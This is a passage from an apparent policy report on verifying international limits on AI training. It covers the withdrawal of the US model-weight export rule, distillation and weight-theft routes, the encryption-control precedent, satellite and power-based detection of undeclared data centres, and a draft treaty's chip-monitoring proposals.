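This amounted to a training limit of 10²⁶ operations for those data centres. It would have been a useful trial of on-site checks, although the auditors would have worked largely from the operator's own logs.

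### Withdrawal and what remained

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May, according to GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress. Two days before that deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the rule. Under Secretary Jeffery Kessler told enforcement officials not to enforce it, including its control on model weights, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*.

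The complaints behind this decision were mostly about chips. The rule sorted more than 100 countries into tiers, and many of them objected. Nvidia and AMD argued that the limits would push customers towards Chinese suppliers, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. The European Commission complained about "second-tier status" for some EU members. The weight control was withdrawn along with the chip limits, so we can learn little from its withdrawal about whether it would have worked.

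BIS said in its spring 2025 regulatory agenda that it would rescind only "portions" of the rule, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026). This left open whether the control on model weights would survive. Pillsbury, another law firm, notes that companies had to judge the risks for themselves. In the November 2026 rule, the government rescinded the regulations and stated that it had never enforced them, The Vanguard USA reports.

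The older restrictions on chips remained in place, including licence requirements for about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The new control on data centres also covers software and technology associated with the chips (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). A company may therefore need a licence to send a foreign customer technical data about a chip, but not to send model weights trained on it.

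Closed weights have no entry of their own on the US control list, so they should fall under the general rules for unlisted items. An exporter would still need a licence to send them to an embargoed country or a blacklisted company, or to support certain weapons programmes. Transfers to most other recipients do not need a licence, and BIS would normally have no record of them.

### How a model can reach another country

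A government can obtain a foreign model in several ways, which leave different evidence in different hands.

| Route | Main evidence | What the evidence usually cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed transfer | licence application, security audits, recipient's access logs | copies that the recipient made later |
| Open release | public download page | everyone who has a copy |
| Theft | developer's network and access logs | where the copies went |
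| Training on another model's outputs | provider's account records and stored questions | what the customer trained with the answers |

Licensed transfers leave the best records, but even these become unreliable once someone makes an unauthorised copy. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted the weights online for anyone to download. Meta's list of approved applicants then included only a small share of the people who had the model.

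It is easy to confirm that an openly released model is available, but much harder to tell who is using it, because people can share copies and run them offline.

Theft of model weights may leave no trace. The developer still has its own copy, so a material balance would show nothing missing, whereas a stocktake will show when chips have been stolen from a warehouse.

A company may be slow to notice that an employee is copying its technical data, as the case of former Google engineer Linwei Ding shows. Over about a year from May 2022, Ding copied more than 1,000 confidential files on Google's AI chips and data centres to a personal cloud account. He avoided detection by pasting the material into a notes program and converting it to PDFs. Google discovered the copying months after it had ended, and a US jury convicted him in January 2026. The files contained technical data rather than model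 weights, but customs would have been no more able to detect them.

### Training on another model's answers

A developer can also copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights, through a method called distillation. The developer sends the model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Companies routinely use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, but many forbid customers to distill their models.

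In February 2026 Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, but it said the companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it had identified the companies through network addresses, details of the requests and information from other firms.

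DeepSeek had answered a similar accusation from OpenAI the year before. In material published with a paper in *Nature*, it said it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, but that web pages in its training data contained some text from OpenAI's models. Critics called Anthropic's complaint hypocritical because AI companies had trained their own models on other people's writing without permission. In 2025 Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. Some critics also doubted that 150,000 exchanges could have helped DeepSeek much.

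The charge of hypocrisy may affect how much sympathy Anthropic deserves, but it is irrelevant to whether the three companies collected the answers. The doubt about numbers is more relevant, but even a small set of good examples can improve a model substantially. DeepSeek had used only about 800,000 to teach smaller models to reason. The larger difficulty is that Anthropic holds the logs, so outsiders cannot easily check who owned the accounts. Even complete logs would not be enough to determine how much the answers had improved any of the three companies' models.

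Nor would the weight control have covered this, because BIS had deliberately left access over the internet alone.

### What a copied model does to a training limit

A limit on training does not by itself stop a country from obtaining a model that someone else trained, either before the limit took effect or in breach of it.

Running a model takes far less hardware than training it. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the terabyte of weights in the example fits on 13 chips, and two ordinary eight-chip servers can run the model. Training it could have taken 145,000 chips for 100 days. Monitors who counted a country's chips accurately enough to rule out the training run could easily overlook two servers. Those servers could handle only a limited number of users, but that might be enough for a military laboratory.

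A limit on training would also make existing weights more valuable. If nobody is allowed to train a replacement for the best model, a thief has more reason to steal it and its owner can charge more for a copy.

A country can also continue training from weights made elsewhere. DeepSeek did this openly in January 2025 with Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model whose weights Meta had published. Meta had trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb gives the computation:

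FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek then trained the model further on its 800,000 examples, most of which came from its own, larger reasoning model. Even if each example had been 10,000 tokens long, this would have required only:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (8 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOP

A single H100 could do DeepSeek's additional training of Meta's published model in about 100 days. The resulting model was much better at competition mathematics than the original. Under a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, Meta's training run would clearly have exceeded the limit, while DeepSeek's additional training would have used only about 1/300 of it.

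The parties to an agreement could close this gap by counting all the computation behind a model, including work by earlier developers. However, a student who adjusted Llama 3.3 on one chip would then break a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. To avoid this, the agreement would need an allowance for small additions, like the 25 per cent in the US rule. It would also have to stop developers from using the allowance repeatedly, because four successive additions of 25 per cent would multiply the total by 1.25⁴, or about 2.4.

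To count earlier work, monitors also need to know where a model came from. Further training usually changes weights only slightly, so comparing two models' weights can suggest that one was developed from the other. In July 2025, an anonymous group called HonestAGI used statistical similarities to argue that Huawei had built one of its Pangu models on a model from Alibaba, which Huawei denied. This comparison was possible because both companies had published their weights, but a government with a stolen model would have no reason to publish it.

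### The encryption controls of the 1990s

The United States has tried before to stop software from spreading. Until 1996 it classed strong encryption as a munition. Encryption scrambles messages so that only someone with the key can read them, and officials worried that foreign governments and criminals would use it to hide from US intelligence.

The controls did affect companies that obeyed them. Netscape, for example, sold a web browser with 128-bit keys in the United States but offered most foreign customers a version with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and in 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student in California, cracked one in three and a half hours with about 250 computers. The controls left millions of people abroad with weaker protection for years.

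The controls were much less effective against people who tried to get around them. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon reached other countries. US officials investigated him for three years before closing the case without charges. Supporters later exported a new version legally by printing its source code in books, which the rules did not cover. Volunteers in Europe then scanned more than 6,000 pages to recreate the program.

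Foreign companies also wrote their own encryption software. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries. By then the rules were costing US companies sales without keeping strong encryption from many determined buyers, and the government relaxed most of them in January 2000.

Weights are harder to reproduce than encryption software. A competent programmer with a textbook could write a strong encryption program, but recreating the weights of a leading model takes a huge amount of computing power. Printing the weights would also be impractical, because at two characters per byte and 5,000 characters per page, the terabyte in the example would fill 400 million pages. A control on weights might therefore stay effective for longer than one on encryption software, if the developer keeps the weights secret and no foreign competitor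 publishes a comparable model.

Once a copy gets out, this advantage disappears. People can share a terabyte today about as easily as they shared PGP in 1991. A government might also struggle to forbid publication. In the encryption cases, some US courts treated source code as speech protected by the Constitution. It is unclear whether judges would extend this protection to model weights, which no human can read.

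### Protecting weights where they are stored

If officials can neither observe a transfer nor reverse it, the best time to act is before the first copy leaves. Some of the Diffusion Rule's conditions for storing weights abroad took this approach. They required a facility to have patrolling guards or an intrusion alarm, windowless rooms for the main servers, storage devices not shared with other organisations, and background checks on staff.

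It also had to limit how fast data could leave. According to AGORA, operators had to set a maximum output rate for every connection through which someone could reach the weights. If that rate was high enough to let the weights out within six months, people could use the connection only through a narrow interface, such as one that accepts questions and returns answers. For a terabyte, the critical rate is:

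10¹² bytes ÷ 15.8 million seconds ≈ 63,000 bytes per second

This is about 20,000 times slower than the 10-gigabit connection at the start of the section, but still fast enough to send answers to roughly 300 users at once, if each receives 50 tokens a second at four bytes per token. A popular service has to send much more, so a speed limit alone cannot protect its weights. The operator must also make sure that the outgoing data contains answers and not pieces of the weights.

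Some companies have adopted similar measures voluntarily. In May 2025 Anthropic said it had begun limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. Stealing the weights would then take longer, which gives the company more time to notice. But in a 2024 study, Sella Nevo and colleagues at the RAND Corporation found 38 ways to steal weights, including bribing employees and tampering with hardware before delivery. They thought protection against the most capable governments would take years to develop and need help from intelligence agencies.

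Security at the source does nothing about weights that a developer publishes, and it offers little protection if the developer's own government wants to share its weights with an ally. It is also expensive, and companies that compete on speed may resent the restrictions on their engineers.

Even so, it has a better chance of working than a licence requirement alone. A licence requirement mainly restrains people who apply for a licence, while a guarded room and a slow connection also hinder thieves. The logs these measures produce may also be the only evidence that somebody has taken a copy.

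The guards and access rules that protect model weights would also keep out foreign inspectors verifying a training limit, whom a company might reasonably suspect of wanting the weights. The parties would have to agree in advance on what inspectors could see. They might let inspectors measure the capacity of the cables leaving the building and read the logs of outgoing data, but not connect anything to the machines that hold the weights.

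## Finding undeclared data centres from outside

Inspectors can negotiate access to a data centre only if they know it exists. A government that wanted to hide a training run could use chips it had smuggled in or made domestically, and put them in a building it never declared. That building might not appear in shipment records, but it would still need electricity, give off heat and employ people.

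### A supermarket or a small city

How easily monitors can find the building depends mostly on its size. Doubling the H100's 700 watts to 1.4 kilowatts makes a reasonable allowance for the rest of the server, the network and the cooling. The chips for a 100-day run of 10²⁴ FLOP and for one of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would then draw:

290 × 1.4 kW ≈ 0.4 MW

145,000 × 1.4 kW ≈ 200 MW

The smaller load is about as much power as a large supermarket uses. The chips would fit in a corner of an existing warehouse, with cooling units on the roof like those of an office block and a single diesel generator for backup.

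The larger load equals the average consumption of about 170,000 American homes. The site would need its own substation and nearly 70 backup generators of 3 MW each. It would also have to remove a lot of heat. One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI's *Methodology* calculates from the fans that the towers can remove about 210 MW of heat, which almost exactly matches the figure in a permit document.

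At the $30 billion per gigawatt that Epoch AI gives as a typical cost, the larger site would cost about $6 billion and the smaller one about $12 million. Many companies could spend $12 million without attracting attention.

### Who holds the evidence

Different people hold the evidence for each of these signs, and an international body would need different permissions to get it.

| Evidence | Who holds it | What causes false alarms | Access needed |
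|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and thermal images | image companies, governments | warehouses, factories, ordinary data centres | none from space; permission for aircraft |
| Electricity use | utilities, grid operators | metal smelters, cryptocurrency mines | a law or treaty that lets utilities share customers' data |
| Building and pollution permits | local authorities | projects that nobody builds | none if public; otherwise the government's cooperation |
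| Orders for cooling and power equipment | manufacturers, dealers | hospitals, factories, ordinary data centres | reporting duties in the manufacturers' countries |
| Loans and payments | banks, financial regulators | ordinary property and technology deals | exceptions to bank secrecy |
| Reports from insiders | staff, builders, neighbours | mistakes, grudges, planted stories | a safe channel and private interviews |

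Only the first row is largely independent of the suspected government. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) also classes energy monitoring as something a country can do without the other side's approval, but partly because the country could get the grid data through espionage. An international body would have to wait for a member state to share what its spies had found, and might not be able to check that information.

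### Reading a satellite image

Epoch AI distinguishes an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory by its combination of cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation. A large building with only lorries and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

The visible features of data centres vary between countries and companies. Substations in China are often inside a building. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, although a single data centre can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

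Infrared images can help find undeclared data centres, because chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for buildings whose temperature stays within a narrow range all day, since data centres run and cool their chips around the clock. But refrigerated warehouses may also run day and night, and satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres.

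According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), satellite images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 MW but may miss smaller ones. The 200 MW site is 20 times that size, and the 0.4 MW site is one twenty-fifth of it.

Even a large site is easier to recognise if analysts already know roughly where to look. The Federation of American Scientists considers ordinary satellite photographs poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch. Epoch AI usually starts with news reports, company announcements or databases. For example, after reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched images of the county and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

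Searching a whole country is possible but laborious. Commercial images start at about $15 per square kilometre, so covering Malaysia once would cost at least $5 million. Analysts would then have to examine the images and buy new ones to look for changes.

Monitors would have the best chance of spotting an undeclared data centre during construction, when land clearing, foundations and roofs are easy to see. A data centre usually takes 18 to 30 months to plan and build, which could give monitors much more warning than a three-month training run. But a developer can save time by using an existing building. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI installed 100,000 chips in a former appliance factory in Memphis in about four months.

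The Memphis site still needed a lot of equipment outdoors. By April 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines there, though xAI had permits for only 15, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Images can also expose false claims of progress. In April 2025, a developer in the United Arab Emirates announced that the steel structures of a data centre were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations.

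### From cooling fans to chips

Once analysts have found a data centre, they can estimate its power from the number and size of its cooling units. Epoch AI expects its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80 per cent of the time. For an estimate of 200 MW, that range is 143 to 280 MW, or about 100,000 to 200,000 chips at 1.4 kW each.

Mistaking one kind of cooler for another can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI first calculated that a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin used 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of its size. The analysts had treated air-cooled condensers as cooling towers.

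The type of chip also affects how much computing power a site gets from each megawatt. Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW of computing equipment, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. For Google's Omaha site, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives figures of 237 MW and 199,000 H100-equivalents, or nearly 1.8 times as much computing power per megawatt. An analyst who assumed the wrong chips could badly misjudge the largest training run that a site could complete.

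Satellite images can sometimes show that a data centre is operating. At the Huawei site, Epoch AI noticed coloured smears on some of the fans. Moving blades leave these smears because satellites record different colours at slightly different moments, so the fans were evidently spinning. But they would spin whether the chips were training a model or serving customers, so the smears don't show which the chips were doing.

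### Electricity, equipment and money

A utility meters each customer's consumption, so it doesn't need to estimate it from cooling fans. It can also see whether the load is steady day and night, as a data centre's often is. If utilities shared their records, they would be especially useful for finding mid-sized sites that satellites miss.

A developer could avoid this by generating its own electricity. Wasil and colleagues point out that a data centre inside a power plant could be hard to detect, because the plant already has large electrical equipment and gives off heat. Monitors would have to compare the fuel the plant burned with the electricity it delivered to the grid, and investigate any shortfall.

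*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that data centres contain many specialised components besides chips, and suggests that suppliers' documents could reveal hidden sites. An agreement could require manufacturers to report large orders of chillers, transformers and generators, much as governments had to report sales of fermenters to Iraq. An order for 70 large generators would warrant questions, but a single generator would not stand out among orders from hospitals and hotels.

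Banks might notice a $6 billion project, especially if the borrower had no obvious business. But shell companies can disguise the borrower, and a government can pay from its own budget without a loan. Financial records are therefore more likely to expose a private company than a secret state project.

### The plans for 115,000 Nvidia chips in western China

In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 Nvidia H100 and H200 chips in 39 data centres, mostly in Xinjiang and Qinghai. US rules at the time barred the sale of these chips to China. The reporters learned of the plans from investment approvals, tenders and company filings, in which operators named the chips they wanted to use, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*.

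The documents show that Nyocor, an energy company, planned to install 625 servers with about 5,000 H100s in several phases. It intended to lease the first 250 to a company called Infinigence AI, The Decoder reports.

One state-owned compound in Yiwu County, Xinjiang, would house about 70 per cent of the computing power, or some 80,500 chips. Bloomberg confirmed that a data centre was being built on the outskirts of Yiwu, according to The Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers*. By June 2025, at least seven of the 39 projects had begun construction or won contracts to provide AI computing, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*.

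At 1.4 kW per chip, the Yiwu compound would draw about 113 MW, enough to make it easy to find in satellite images. The other 38 sites would average about 900 chips and 1.3 MW each, so images alone would probably have missed most of them, but the documents revealed both large and small projects.

But a planning document only shows what somebody hopes to build. Bloomberg found no direct proof that the chips had arrived, and no explanation in the project documents of how the companies would get them. People familiar with US investigations doubted that any smuggling network could supply over 100,000 restricted chips. Two senior Biden administration officials thought there were about 25,000 in all of China. The Asia Business Daily nevertheless presented the chips as already secured in its headline, although it questioned in the article whether China could get them.

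The developers also had reasons to exaggerate. Local authorities offered free electricity quotas and operating subsidies, so a company might have promised better chips than it expected to obtain. Nvidia said building a working data centre with smuggled chips was impractical, but it had an interest in playing down the problem.

The doubts about supply have since weakened. US officials now think smugglers have brought at least 115,000 restricted chips into China, according to Bloomberg's sources, as summarised by Engadget. This makes the plans more believable but does not show that any of the chips went to Xinjiang. Spinning fans at Yiwu would not show that either, because Huawei's chips need cooling too.

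If all 80,500 chips reached Yiwu and could work together at the speed assumed earlier, they could complete a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about 180 days. The documents alone would therefore have given an international inspectorate good reason to ask for a visit.

Such documents might not be available under a training limit. The companies could name restricted Nvidia chips openly because the US ban did not make it illegal to own them in China. If an agreement prohibited the project itself, a company could describe the building as a warehouse, and the government could keep the permits secret.

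### Malaysia's disclosure plan

Malaysia plans to make data centre operators disclose their electricity use and chip imports, which would provide some of this information directly. Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced the plan on 12 November 2026. He said the government also needed to know where each data centre was and who was behind it, according to Malaysiakini's *政府将立法监管数据中心，研究取缔管制晶片再出口* (2026).

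The minister was mainly concerned about smuggling. He said some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported chips and then sent them abroad. Comparing the two disclosures could expose this. A data centre that declares 10,000 H100s could draw about 14 MW at full load. If it never draws more than 5 MW, many of the chips may be idle, still in boxes or gone. US officials used similar reasoning about OBON, the Thai company that allegedly bought more servers than it could power.

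The comparison would justify an inspection but could not replace one. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* warns that differences in how much power chips use and a lack of physical audits could undermine the plan. An operator could also run other equipment to make up the missing load.

For a training limit, the opposite mismatch would be more worrying, where a building uses 14 MW but declares no AI chips. The Malaysian plan might not reveal what was inside, because operators would have to declare only chips subject to US export controls (Johari, *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*, The Straits Times, 2026). An operator could fill a hall with Chinese chips outside those controls without declaring them.

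The Digital Ministry does not expect to present its data-centre bill to parliament until 2027, and only if the government approves it. In late November, the trade ministry still had no details from operators about their customers in China. Some operators may not have these details themselves, because they provide only the building and power, while tenants bring their own servers and rent them to others.

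Malaysia has approved 117 data centres that could eventually draw about 23,500 MW, according to The Straits Times' *Strict environmental conditions imposed on data centres, says Malaysian PM Anwar*. They would average about 200 MW each, so a site big enough for the larger training run would look ordinary there. Monitors would notice it mainly because it was missing from the official list, so a complete list of lawful data centres is very useful for finding unlawful ones.

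### Many small sites

A developer could try to avoid satellite detection by splitting the larger run across 29 sites with 5,000 chips each. Each site would draw 7 MW, too little for satellites to detect reliably.

However, monitors would then have 29 chances to find part of the project. If they had only a 5 per cent chance of finding each site, independently of the others, the chance of finding at least one would be:

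1 − 0.95²⁹ ≈ 0.77, or 77 per cent

The real chance could be much lower, because a disguise that works at one site may work at all of them. But finding one site could lead inspectors to the rest through shared suppliers, staff or network connections.

The smaller run gives monitors no such advantage, because all 290 chips fit in one room. A country may also have tens of thousands of buildings with a similar electrical load. If a screening method wrongly flagged 1 per cent of 20,000 buildings, inspectors would have to visit 200 sites with no undeclared data centre, and the method could still have missed the building that had one.

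Some developers might go further and build data centres underground or underwater. Geophysical instruments can help detect underground construction, and an underwater site could release its heat into the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) says it is unclear whether anyone could build underwater data centres large enough to train the most advanced models.

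It is uncertain how much computing power has escaped notice so far, even where nobody is deliberately hiding it. Epoch AI estimates that its public database covered 45 per cent of the world's AI computing power in November 2026, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 78 per cent. The database concentrates on large, recent sites, so an inspectorate with more staff and legal powers should do better.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the first part of verification to fail as the training limit gets lower. Tracking new chips from the factory would keep the problem from growing, but existing chips could still be enough for many small training runs.

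### What insiders can add

A complete map of data centres would not show who was using them or for what. Epoch AI has detailed estimates for the Omaha site, but it labels the identification of Google DeepMind as the user "speculative". Companies often keep their rental agreements secret.

Evidence from outside a data centre usually reveals little about what its chips are computing. Insiders are the main exception, because an engineer who works there may know what the chips are training. Insiders could also report a room with 290 chips that no satellite would find. But a small project needs few people, and its managers can choose them carefully.

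Anyone who reports a secret government project risks prison or worse. Wasil and colleagues recommend anonymous channels, legal support, job protection and cooperation between countries to protect informants. They also suggest regular interviews with staff, because an employer might stop them from contacting inspectors. In a dangerous case, the inspectorate would need a country willing to take in the informant and their family.

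A 2025 California law protects some employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks, but it would offer little protection to a technician at a secret data centre in another country.

Rewards could give insiders another reason to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crimes 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties. After the investment bank Merrill Lynch agreed to pay $415 million in 2016 for misusing customers' money, three informants received $83 million between them.

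An international inspectorate probably couldn't copy this directly because it would have no fines to share, so governments would have to pay into a fund for rewards. They should also avoid tying rewards to the value of the site. If the reward were 1 per cent of that value, an informant would receive $60 million for revealing the 200 MW data centre, which satellites would probably find anyway, but only $120,000 for revealing the 0.4 MW one.

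Large rewards also attract false reports, and people may lie for other reasons. An Iraqi defector known as Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. The United States presented his claims to the Security Council in February 2003, before invading Iraq. He admitted in 2011 that he had made them up. An inspectorate should therefore pay only after confirming a report, ideally by visiting the building.

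## Checking what a declared data centre computes

An inspector inside a data centre sees the same racks of servers whether the chips are training a model or answering customers' questions. To verify a training limit, inspectors need a way to check what the chips are computing that works even if the operator, who controls the machines, is lying.

### A draft treaty with a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, wants governments to halt the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. In November 2025 its researchers published a draft treaty for this purpose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty proposes the following limits.

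| Computation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | no report or approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | advance report, approval by inspectors, approved methods only |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | banned |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model from before the treaty | banned |

Three H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed for 100 days can complete a run of 10²² FLOP, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 290. The ceiling is low even by 2025 standards. DeepSeek used about three times as much computation as the ceiling allows to train its V3 model, and between 50 and 100 existing models had exceeded the ceiling by the middle of that year. Scher and colleagues chose it partly to leave a margin for improvements in algorithms. The head of the treaty's technical body could change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United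 States and China both approved it.

The draft counts every operation in full, even at lower precision, so a developer could not stay under the ceiling by switching to 8-bit arithmetic. Its rules for further training of an existing model are looser. DeepSeek used at most about 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOP to train Meta's Llama 3.3 on DeepSeek's own examples, which would have been too little to require a report.

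For a run between the two main thresholds, the developer would submit its code, its training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre would both have to approve the run in writing before it started.

### Sixteen chips outside the system

Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility. Chips count as a group if they are in the same place, work together over a network, or have links between servers faster than 25 gigabits per second in total. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals.

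Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, using 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed, would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. An owner of 16 undeclared chips could therefore easily pass the reporting threshold but would need years to break the ban.

Governments would have 120 days to find all larger groups of chips and register their location, type, number, connections and, where available, serial numbers. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had overseen its destruction.

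Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller groups of chips might have to move them into a bigger facility and use them remotely.

The 16-chip limit is hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents, but are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. To find sites that small, monitors would depend on sales records, informants and the honesty of national authorities.

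### Who may inspect

The draft provides for continuous monitoring at declared sites. A country could request a challenge inspection at other suspected sites. The host would have to grant access within 24 hours, during which officials could watch the site and search anyone leaving. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

An operator can stop a training run and delete its logs in well under 24 hours, but would have trouble removing hundreds of servers from a building under surveillance. Challenge inspections would therefore be better at finding undeclared chips than at determining what those chips had computed.

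Every challenge inspection would also need the agreement of the treaty's executive council, which would at first consist of the United States and China. As the treaty is drafted, either country could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. UNSCOM's inspectors did not need Iraq's permission to inspect sites there.

### Six layers of verification

The draft lists ways to monitor declared chips but leaves the choice to the technical body. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, most of them at the RAND Corporation, is more detailed. It draws on 18 expert interviews and proposes six "layers" of verification, each a largely separate source of evidence.

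| Layer | What it would involve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | chips keep traces of their work for confidential analysis | some current chips may be too insecure |
| Network taps | devices vetted by both sides copy the data passing between chips | the strongest versions need new hardware |
| Sensors outside chips | meters estimate how much the chips computed, and trusted computers rerun samples | both techniques have unsolved problems |
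| Whistleblower programmes | staff report violations through protected channels | a small, loyal team may stay silent |
| Interviews | inspectors question staff and compare their answers | some people lie well |
| National intelligence | governments use agents, intercepted messages and hacking | other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues think each layer could eventually verify compliance on its own, and that several together would make up for one another's failures. If three layers each missed 20 per cent of violations, and their failures were unrelated, only 0.8 per cent of violations would escape all three (0.2³). But the three technical layers would share some weaknesses, such as being unable to monitor a chip that was missing from the register.

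The three layers that rely on people could start fairly soon. Baker and colleagues expect that operators will be able to get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

They also designed their system to oversee thousands of chips running for several months. The MIRI draft bans a run that needs only 290 chips for 100 days, so its verifiers would have to find much smaller violations.

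### Counting, seals and cameras

Inspectors would start by comparing the chips on site with the register, which requires entering the building and opening the servers. They should also switch on a random sample, since the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly showed auditors thousands of dummy machines. This method works today and proves that the declared chips are present.

A seal on a server shows whether anyone has opened the server since the last visit. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has more than 23,000 seals in nuclear facilities. A seal is less informative on a working server than on a container of uranium, because the operator can give the server a different job over the network without touching the seal.

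Seals are most useful on chips that are meant to be off. Inspectors can disconnect a server, seal its power socket and check later that the seal is intact. As a fallback, the MIRI draft requires the operator to switch off any group of chips whose activity the technical body cannot verify. This rule would work today, but it could be very expensive.

Cameras show whether anybody has entered a room, moved a server or changed the cables. The IAEA uses more than 1,400 of them, and UNSCOM used them at Iraqi factories. Somebody has to fill and empty a factory's fermenters, but a chip can switch from inference to training with nobody in the room. Cameras in a data centre would therefore mainly help to detect tampering with the seals, cables and meters that other methods depend on.

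### Limiting the links between chips

In ordinary large-scale training, many chips work on different examples and then combine their adjustments to the weights before the next step. Suppose the model has 70 billion parameters and each adjustment takes two bytes. Sending one full set over a 25-gigabit link takes:

7 × 10¹⁰ × 16 bits ÷ (2.5 × 10¹⁰ bits per second) ≈ 45 seconds

Inspectors could allow fast links within small groups of chips but only slow ones between them. A training step often takes about a second, so chips training a model across several groups would spend nearly all their time waiting for data from other groups. Serving customers requires far less traffic between groups, because each group can hold its own copy of the model and answer separate questions.

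To restrict the speed of the links between chips, inspectors would need to examine the cabling, install or approve the network equipment, and seal it. They would then know that the chips could not efficiently carry out ordinary large-scale training, even if nobody looked at what the chips were computing. The equipment exists, but the method works only while training needs much faster links than inference. Scher and colleagues say that this was true of the algorithms of 2025. A company that serves a very large model may also need fast links among more chips than inspectors would like to allow.

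### Detecting training from electricity use

Ordinary training also leaves a pattern in a data centre's electricity use. The chips draw a lot of power while they calculate and less while they exchange results, so consumption rises and falls roughly once a second. Answering customers' requests does not normally produce such a steady rhythm, because the requests arrive at different times.

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested whether a meter on a building's power supply could pick up this rhythm. They simulated five-minute recordings of data centres that were either training a model or serving customers, with some smaller training jobs in the background. Their program detected at least 96 per cent of the training runs that nobody had tried to hide, while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the other recordings. The meter needs to take only about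 two readings a second.

A day has 288 five-minute periods, so a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would produce about three false alarms a day at a compliant data centre. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the results over a whole day and lowered the false-alarm rate to about one in 1,000. They tried eight ways of disguising training. The most effective hid it in up to 73 per cent of the five-minute recordings, but the combined test still caught 87 per cent of the disguised runs within a day. Nearly all the runs it missed would have gone undetected even with longer monitoring.

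In a test with a very small model, training with this disguise took 93 per cent more computation to reach the same quality. If that held for large models, a developer who needed 290 chips without the disguise would need about 560 with it to finish in the same time.

The detection rates come entirely from simulations in which the hidden run accounted for at least 20 per cent of the computing load. A 290-chip run in a data centre with 10,000 chips would account for about 3 per cent, so inspectors would probably need meters on individual rows or racks. Equipment that smooths a building's power use could also hide the rhythm, and operators may install it to help the electricity grid. Inspectors would need to put their meter between that equipment and the chips.

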